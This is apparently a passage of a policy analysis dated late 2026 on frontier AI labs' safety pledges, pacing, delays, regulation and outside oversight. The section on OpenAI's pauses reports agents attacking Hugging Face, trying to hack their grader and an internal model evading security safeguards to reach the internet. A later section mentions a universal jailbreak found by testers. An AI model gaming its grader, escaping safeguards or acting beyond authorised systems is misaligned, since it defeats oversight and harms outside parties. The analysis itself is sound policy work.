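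None of the seven promises carried a fine when the company made it. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law discourages a company from secretly ignoring its policy, but it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from announcing version 3.0 of its policy.

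Kaplan's point about rivals is most convincing for a long pause. Writing a report takes the same effort whatever other companies do, but a lab that pauses falls further behind each week that they keep going. Labs could try to solve this by agreeing to pause together, but American competition law may make that difficult. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists an agreement to pause when models fail certain safety tests as a useful form of cooperation, but he warns that regulators might treat some safety agreements as competitors conspiring to limit output.

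Felstead adds that even a groundless fear of prosecution could deter the labs from making safety agreements, and he proposes that Congress create legal protection for genuine ones. Anthropic asked for official guidance on the subject in 2024. The labs therefore have some justification for saying that they can't simply bind their rivals by contract. But each lab could keep its own promise and campaign for the law to change, rather than weaken the promise.

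### Revision or retreat?

The labs generally defend themselves by saying they wrote these policies before they knew what the technology would be like. Altman cites GPT-2, which OpenAI was nervous about releasing in 2019. He now calls that worry misplaced, and hardly anyone would want OpenAI to keep treating such a weak model as dangerous. A company that could never change its safety rules would waste effort on harmless models, might miss new dangers, and would probably write vaguer rules next time.

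A reader can test this defence by asking what the company learned. If researchers find that a test doesn't measure the danger it was designed for, replacing the test is a revision. Competition is a less convincing reason, because Anthropic's founders knew in 2023 that OpenAI and Google were racing them, and the point of promising to pause was that Anthropic might have to do so when others didn't. Anthropic can fairly say it also learned that its rivals and the government wouldn't adopt the equally strict rules Amodei had hoped for. That explains why the promise became harder to keep, but it doesn't show that pausing would be any less useful if a model became too dangerous to build.

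What replaced the promise also matters. Suppose a lab drops a rule that would delay a launch by three months and introduces an outside review that can delay it just as long. The new rule may protect people just as well. If the review can only produce a report, the lab has given up the delay and kept only the easier task of reporting. By this standard, Anthropic revised how it reports on risks in version 3.0 and retreated on what it would do about them.

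Anthropic did announce the change, give its reasons and let people argue with them. OpenAI has done less with the Charter clause, whose status readers have to guess from two documents on its website. OpenAI could do better in July 2027, when the four years of its computing pledge end, by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that its researchers used to work on aligning superintelligence.

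## Can a leading lab slow down without its rivals?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that a lab that stops alone falls behind and may not make anyone safer. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work while their rivals were free to continue. Critics often ask leading labs for this kind of unilateral restraint, and outsiders could now observe what happened when two labs tried it to a limited extent.

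### Pauses, endorsements and an accord

OpenAI slowed down first, after losing control of its own agents. According to Amodei's September essay, the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also tried to hack the program that graded its performance, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September an internal model got around OpenAI's security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and that the company delayed training its most powerful models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to the tasks and systems OpenAI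 had authorised.

Any company whose product breaks into other people's computers has reasons to stop and fix it, whatever its rivals are doing. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that behaved well in tests. They suggest that a leading lab can stop for a few weeks without falling behind, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index by November.

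Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet. He asked the industry for pacing, which means slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct though the details needed work.

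Agreeing was easy because Amodei hadn't asked anyone to accept a particular speed. He committed Anthropic to only one step that day, which was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman soon said that pacing didn't mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid, according to Asianet Newsable. But he did say that development should be slower than it could be, because safety tests and monitoring are expensive.

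On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Its main value for pacing may come later, because any future limit will need auditors who already know how the labs work.

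OpenAI's leaders have since asked for more than the accord contains. Pachocki had already written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared safety standards. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed such standards, along with limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would change over time. A few hours earlier, Amodei had made a similar request, asking regulators to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an expert agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no figures.

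### What Anthropic held back

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns its basic abilities from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

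At the same time, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. These transfers could matter more than the delay to the next model, which may end in January, because the people can go on doing safety research for years if Anthropic leaves them there.

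Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, and the wait gives people time to study each model before it helps to build the next. He is asking Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier lab whose new model is much more capable than the last, and to let an agency extend it.

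How far a wait sets a lab back depends on how much the new model would speed up its research. Suppose it would double the lab's research speed. Research that takes 90 days with the old model would then take 45 with the new one, so a 90-day wait would set the lab back 45 days. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| How much faster research would go with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
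|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Waiting therefore slows a lab slightly when AI gives researchers modest help, and much more as AI takes over their work. This is a sensible design for a speed limit on self-improvement, but Anthropic's version delays the company by at most two weeks per model, and probably by much less.

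The exemption for safety research is hard to apply because the same work can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a researcher might use the new model to find training exercises that a model can pass by cheating. Fixing them would make the next model both better aligned and better at programming. techtrenches.dev objects that the company itself decides whether such work is exempt. An embedded evaluator could check some of those decisions, but an agency enforcing a 90-day wait would need a definition that the lab hadn't written.

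### Was it a real pause?

The effective delay may be shorter than six weeks. In a note to his essay, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for part of it, according to UA.News. Anthropic's staff could test ideas on small models in December, then start the large model in January with a better method than they would have had in November.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could take up to half its lead. But in September he had hoped that slowing down would allow an extra year or two for alignment, and six weeks is about an eighth of one year. The delay could weaken Anthropic's competitive position without making much difference to safety.

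The announcement was also less new than it sounded. As techtrenches.dev points out, Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training start. Even the critic at techtrenches.dev believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

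A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for very little. These are good reasons to doubt an outright lie but weaker reasons to doubt an honest exaggeration, since large projects often run late and even the staff might not know whether the November date was realistic.

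Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei estimated in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. If his estimate is roughly right, Anthropic lost months of advantage and was still at the front in November, which counts against the idea that even a short delay is commercially fatal.

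ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence either way, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

Investors may also have liked a different part of the essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own to improve security, and that Claude had made this faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, Mynavi News reports, presumably because investors wondered whether other companies would do the same. Someone who bought Anthropic shares that afternoon could have been betting on Claude's sales without considering the delay. The company had been listed for only eleven days, and no one can tell from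 a single day's price which of these causes moved it.

### What the rivals did in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap in ability to self-improvement, Constantin reports. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of the September essay, but outsiders could see no sign of that direction in Google's launches.

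OpenAI and Anthropic kept launching models too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. Both companies said they had promised to slow down, not to stop, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

Labs release models well after training them, so the autumn's releases don't show how fast each lab was training then. If the labs did slow down after September, customers would notice in 2027. For now, it's hard to find a rival that visibly slowed because Anthropic did. Similarly, Gan's race model predicts that one lab's restraint would achieve only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

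### When two firms will hold back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a law requiring it. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than racing.

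There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The danger depends only on how far that firm has gone past the threshold, so the less capable firm adds nothing to it.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of racing adds one unit of capability, α is 30%, β is 20%, and safety advances half as fast as racing. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow by 5%. For simplicity, suppose also that the danger is the same however far the leader goes past the threshold.

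| Danger of disaster beyond the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| Between 5% and 15% a year | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 15% a year | Both pace |

Racing gives the firms an extra five points of growth a year, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the danger is lower than that, both firms are better off racing, even after allowing for the risk of disaster. An agreement to pace would break down because neither firm would want to keep it.

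The upper limit comes from the leading firm's choice once it has reached the threshold and its rival is still catching up. By racing on, the leader would gain half of 30%, or 15 points of growth a year, which is (1 − *g*)α. If the danger is greater than 15%, it prefers to keep to the threshold, even though it expects the rival to draw level. Racing at all times is then no longer stable, because the leader would stop.

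Between those limits, each firm's best choice depends on the other's. A firm that expects its rival to race past the threshold can't remove the danger by stopping, so it races too. If it expects the rival to stay at the threshold, it has a reason not to cross, because the rival would follow and both would face more danger with no lasting advantage.

In that middle range, statements like those of 12 September could have an effect without binding anyone. If Altman believes that Amodei will hold back, OpenAI has more reason to hold back. But the statements have to be believable, and labs make them less so when they praise pacing while launching new models every few weeks.

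The pacing pattern also allows a firm that is behind to race until it catches up. If Google was behind, its busy autumn is therefore compatible with eventual pacing. It would be a worse sign if Google caught up and kept going at full speed while the others waited.

A leading lab uses up its lead by slowing down. If a rival were racing three months behind, the leader could stop for three months, or go at half speed for six, before the rival caught up. After that, it could no longer reduce the danger alone. For a lab deciding whether to slow down first, the model's most useful implication is probably that it can do so for about as long as its lead lasts, and should spend that time getting the others to agree to slow down too.

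Secrecy makes agreement harder. In another version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before it produces any profit or danger. Suppose two firms agree to go at half speed, but one secretly goes at full speed and its rival finds out after six months. By then, the cheating firm is ahead by three months of full-speed work. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat.

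Labs use their best models internally before releasing them, and outsiders can't see Anthropic's training schedule, so Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any slowdown. The evaluators would need enough access to see a secret training run, and TheZvi doubts that the labs have given them that much.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Leaders who also cared about everyone else would find it easier to slow down. But the model has only two firms, and a third might cross the threshold while the first two were watching each other. Safety research in the model also advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, which leaves out one of the main benefits Anthropic expects from its delay, better safety work by the people it has transferred.

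Faster safety research makes pacing more likely in the model, but it doesn't always rule out a race. If the danger grows steadily as the leader moves away from the threshold, safety research that nearly keeps up keeps the danger small for a long time, so firms may still find it worth racing.

In the model, a short pause also achieves little if AI has already passed the threshold. The danger continues during the pause and falls only as safety catches up. If safety advances half as fast as AI does during a race, six weeks of renewed racing would undo the gains from a six-week pause.

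### Who gains from regulation?

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the September appeals self-serving. He wrote that competition was "coming up fast" and that slowing down benefits incumbents. He added, two months before Anthropic sold shares, that warnings about dangerous AI could be useful hype ahead of a share sale.

Some of Amodei's proposed rules fit Burry's description. Audits, risk reports and resident evaluators would be a small expense for a company worth more than a trillion dollars but a serious one for a new competitor. According to Diario TI, Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, exempting smaller ones. That would protect most start-ups, but a new lab would have to start paying for compliance just as it became a threat to the existing labs.

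The waiting period, by contrast, would make a lab wait if its new model were far ahead of earlier ones, while a competitor with a weaker model could keep working and catch up. An incumbent that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose this rule. People who suspect the labs' motives can therefore judge each rule separately, by whether it hinders the leader more than the challenger. They might support the waiting period and still insist that the government pay for a small lab's audits.

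David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, argued that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models were really dangerous, the two companies should slow down without waiting for a law: "You guys are the frontier." If they didn't, he said, people would know they were only after favourable regulation. He added that demanding particular rules in return for slowing down could amount to blackmail.

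Sacks is right that a model too dangerous to build is too dangerous whether or not Congress acts. Anthropic met part of his challenge eleven weeks later by announcing the delay without a law in place. But if the two companies agreed not to build superintelligence, as he suggests, the other labs could carry on. American competition law might also forbid such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. If Sacks wants companies to restrain themselves, he should at least favour a law that permits them to do it together.

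Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic has good reason to take this seriously, because when it refused the Defense Department's terms in February, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. A judge found that this was probably illegal punishment for criticism. Officials who could block a training run would be able to punish a company far more severely.

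Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants clear procedures for any decision to block a model. Procedures would help if they let a lab appeal quickly to a court and required the agency to publish its reasons. They wouldn't remove the risk of abuse, so the case for such an agency depends on unregulated AI being the greater danger.

Congress may soon have to weigh these arguments. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may not welcome one, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei published his principles about a month before the new Congress meets. He would let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for harm they cause carelessly, which suggests that escaping regulation on easy terms is not his only aim.

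### Will China wait?

Trump's main objection was that too many restrictions could let China overtake the United States. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Bessent has also argued that America can't pause because the Chinese won't.

Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If every American lab slowed by the same amount, the six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If the waits were 90 days, with two new generations of models a year and each new model doubling the speed of research, American labs would lose about three months a year. A lead of six to twelve months would then last two to four years.

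His hope of gaining an extra year or two is harder to reconcile with these figures, because by his own estimate that would use up at least the whole of America's lead. He therefore also wants cooperation with China on safety, and tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of American data centres, which might lengthen the lead. He welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. But neither country has agreed to slow down, and a hotline doesn't let either check how fast the other is training.

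TheZvi thinks Amodei is too worried about China catching up. He believes the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Following another lab is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which methods work. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese labs if they rely heavily on American discoveries, but if they can make the same discoveries themselves, they would close the gap at full speed.

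Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. If the danger beyond the threshold is high enough, China's leaders would have their own reasons to stop there, whatever they thought of the United States. But they would need to believe the danger was real, and Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was similarly alarmed.

Bessent's argument is convincing against a long halt by America alone, but much less so against a delay shorter than the American lead. Everything Anthropic has done so far falls well within that limit. Officials who want to rule out even a 90-day wait would have to show either that the lead is too short to allow one, or that an AI that builds its own successor would be safer if an American company rushed to build it.

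## What can critics change from outside the labs?

Amodei is now asking Congress for binding rules. Critics without a lab have wanted them for longer, and have also turned to attorneys general, courts, independent testers and petitions. Some of these methods work only if a lab cooperates, while others can force it to do something it opposes.

### Bills the labs fought and bills they accepted

A law can bind every lab at once, which labs worried about their rivals say they need. But the law's supporters have to win over a legislature and usually a governor or president, and companies can lobby at every stage.

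In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote a bill, SB 1047, with the support of groups that campaign on AI risk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

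OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after Wiener made many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he wasn't certain. Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

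Newsom then asked a group of experts how California should regulate AI, and Wiener drew on their report for a second bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies that followed certain European or federal rules as complying with California's.

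New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, publicly complained that its definitions were unclear and that it gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident. He also said it could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. He added that banks already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and that courts normally reserve the largest fines for severe violations. Bores was right about small companies, because hardly any start-up could afford such a training run.

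Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
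| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the model's computing, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists RAISE, SB 53 and a 2026 Illinois law among those that Anthropic helped to pass. He may mean the amended version of RAISE, which Anthropic welcomed, but he doesn't mention that the company had criticised the earlier, stronger version.

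Amodei also says Anthropic supported only disclosure at first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. Legislators could learn from the disclosures and write precise rules later. That is a sensible way to regulate something poorly understood, but it takes time, and he concedes that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. Under SB 1047, outside auditors would already have been at work in 2026, when by his account the risks became undeniable.

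Labs founded for safety are supposed to help such laws pass. SB 1047 reached the governor even though three of the largest developers opposed it, so critics can get a strong bill through a legislature without a lab's enthusiastic support. Newsom vetoed it despite Amodei's lukewarm letter. SB 53 had Anthropic's full endorsement, but it also demanded much less, and we can't tell from two bills whether the endorsement or the weaker demands mattered more to Newsom. Both states enacted the duty to disclose but not the ban on releasing dangerous models.

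### What Brussels can demand

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against their developers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and require the source code if the evaluation needs it. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market.

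The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. 3% of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, a thousand times the largest fine under SB 53.

These powers don't depend on a company's cooperation. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how developers can comply with the act, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. The act still binds both companies. But it applies to models that companies offer in Europe, so the Commission can't stop a lab from training a model in California and using it only there. The enforcement powers were also only four months old in early December, and a company could contest a large fine in court for years.

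### The campaign over OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI was more exposed to outside pressure than most companies because it had started as a charity, and in the United States state attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware therefore had a say when OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would give up control of the business. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have received shares and run charitable programmes in areas such as health and education.

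In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees sent both officials an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025). They began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which say its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. The signatories argued that control of a leading AI company served the purpose better than any amount of money could, so the directors would exceed their legal powers if they gave up that control, even at a fair price.

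The signatories also quoted Altman against his own plan. In 2023 he told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and he listed the safeguards, starting with nonprofit control. That testimony made it hard for OpenAI to argue that the safeguards had never mattered. The signatories asked the attorneys general to find out why those safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

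OpenAI dropped that part of the plan on 5 May, about two weeks after the letter, and said it had decided to keep nonprofit control after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The attorneys general had already been examining the plan for months, and Musk was suing to stop it, so we can't know how much the letter influenced the decision.

The attorneys general allowed OpenAI's revised conversion in October 2025, on several conditions. The nonprofit Foundation chooses the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a member of the board. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who were not also directors of the company. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

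The campaigners did not save the caps on investors' profits. The letter had also warned that the nonprofit would lose its exclusive claim to AGI, and OpenAI's new contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights until 2032 to OpenAI's models, including those built after AGI. Control matters more than the division of profits for preventing a catastrophe, so the campaigners probably won the more important part, though the Foundation's directors still have to decide to use that control.

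This is the clearest case of outsiders changing a frontier lab against its wishes. The outsiders needed officials with legal power over the company and had help from former employees, but they didn't need to own a lab or see an unreleased model. The method would be hard to repeat elsewhere. Anthropic and xAI didn't begin as charities, so no attorney general could have used this method to stop them from changing who controls them.

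### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to enforce its founding promises in court. He claimed that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and unfairly enriched itself. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes the case as a $150 billion suit. On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late.

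The first question on the jurors' form was whether the claims met the time limit, and jurors had to stop there if the answer was no, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary. They found the claims were too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. Musk said he would appeal, and asked her for a separate final judgment on these claims so he could do so at once. By mid-October she hadn't issued one and he hadn't filed an appeal.

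Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the judge closed the case, but Mondaq cites later court orders showing that part of it continues. Musk and xAI also accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce. In July she appointed a mediator to settle the whole dispute.

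In a separate case in Texas, Musk's companies say that OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones shut out rival chatbots. OpenAI says the deal isn't exclusive. Apple settled in September, and OpenAI faces a jury trial on 15 March 2027 unless the judge rules in its favour first. If Musk's companies win, their chatbot may reach more customers, but the case wouldn't make OpenAI's models safer.

Musk's Oakland suit failed to enforce the mission, partly because he waited too long to file it. But it made the founders' emails public, and no voluntary evaluator had obtained anything similar.

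OpenAI also used the lawsuit to demand information from its critics. In October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that the company had sent subpoenas to more nonprofits than previously known. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, said the company had also demanded its private messages about the bill. A small charity has to pay a lawyer to answer such a demand, even if a court later narrows it.

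### Testing by invitation

An independent tester can discover that a lab's description of itself is wrong, but usually only if the lab gives it access. METR's review of Anthropic is the most detailed example so far. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff surveys, records of computing use and test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview about 15 people.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of Epoch's capabilities index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all its evidence, METR was less certain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work may have been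 slower.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup by October 2026. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but warned that it might have missed one.

Anthropic staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. If Anthropic's progress has only doubled, either they are exaggerating or most of the work they now do faster isn't what limits progress. In either case, outsiders who had only the staff's word would have been badly misled about Anthropic's progress.

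Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and to say which conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a reader can't tell which explains a particular redaction.

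METR also depends on the labs' goodwill. It takes no payment for its reviews, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A lab that is embarrassed by a review may not invite METR back. So far this hasn't kept METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. It said that Anthropic's published risk report understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

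An earlier review led to a small correction. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" in its February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to change the report and had no other complaint about how the company presented the evidence.

There is no sign yet that METR's findings slowed Anthropic down. Amodei announced the next model's delay 25 days after METR published them, but the company had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus. METR's researchers were working inside Anthropic by then, so they may have had some influence, though Amodei hasn't said so.

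The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has depended on labs' cooperation. At the British summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. No British law required labs to give the institute access to models before release, and five months later Politico reported that most of the leading labs had yet to do so.

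Access later improved. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025 Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past its safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request, and that it had redesigned those safeguards as a result. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. The labs had every reason to want these useful results. A finding that a model shouldn't be released would be a much harder test of the arrangement, because AISI has no power to stop a launch.

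### Petitions and a Senate vote

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no lab announced a pause and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

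The signatories were asking companies to give up money and position, with no way to check who had complied. They also had little to show the public, since the models of 2023 had done nothing very alarming. The letter did bring the subject into the news. Two months later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, but it did not commit them to any action.

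Some later campaigners asked for less. The British parliamentarians who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025 accused Google of breaking a specific promise. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card, its summary of the model's abilities and tests, the same day. Google may have planned to do so anyway. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Hassabis to say he would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs did, which is much easier for a lab's leader to agree to than stopping alone. At Davos four months later, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he said he thought so.

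In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but it has not led to a ban.

Public pressure worked better at blocking legislation. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, as many technology companies wanted. Child-safety groups, state officials, artists and AI safety campaigners objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. If it had passed, SB 53 and RAISE might never have taken effect.

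Safety campaigners then argued about whether to trade away some of this success. Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, two writers on AI policy, proposed accepting a broad federal ban on state AI laws in return for a federal law on frontier safety. Leicht expected worries about children and jobs to crowd out frontier safety, and feared new political funds such as Leading the Future, which Brockman helped finance. On this view, campaigners should make a deal before they get weaker.

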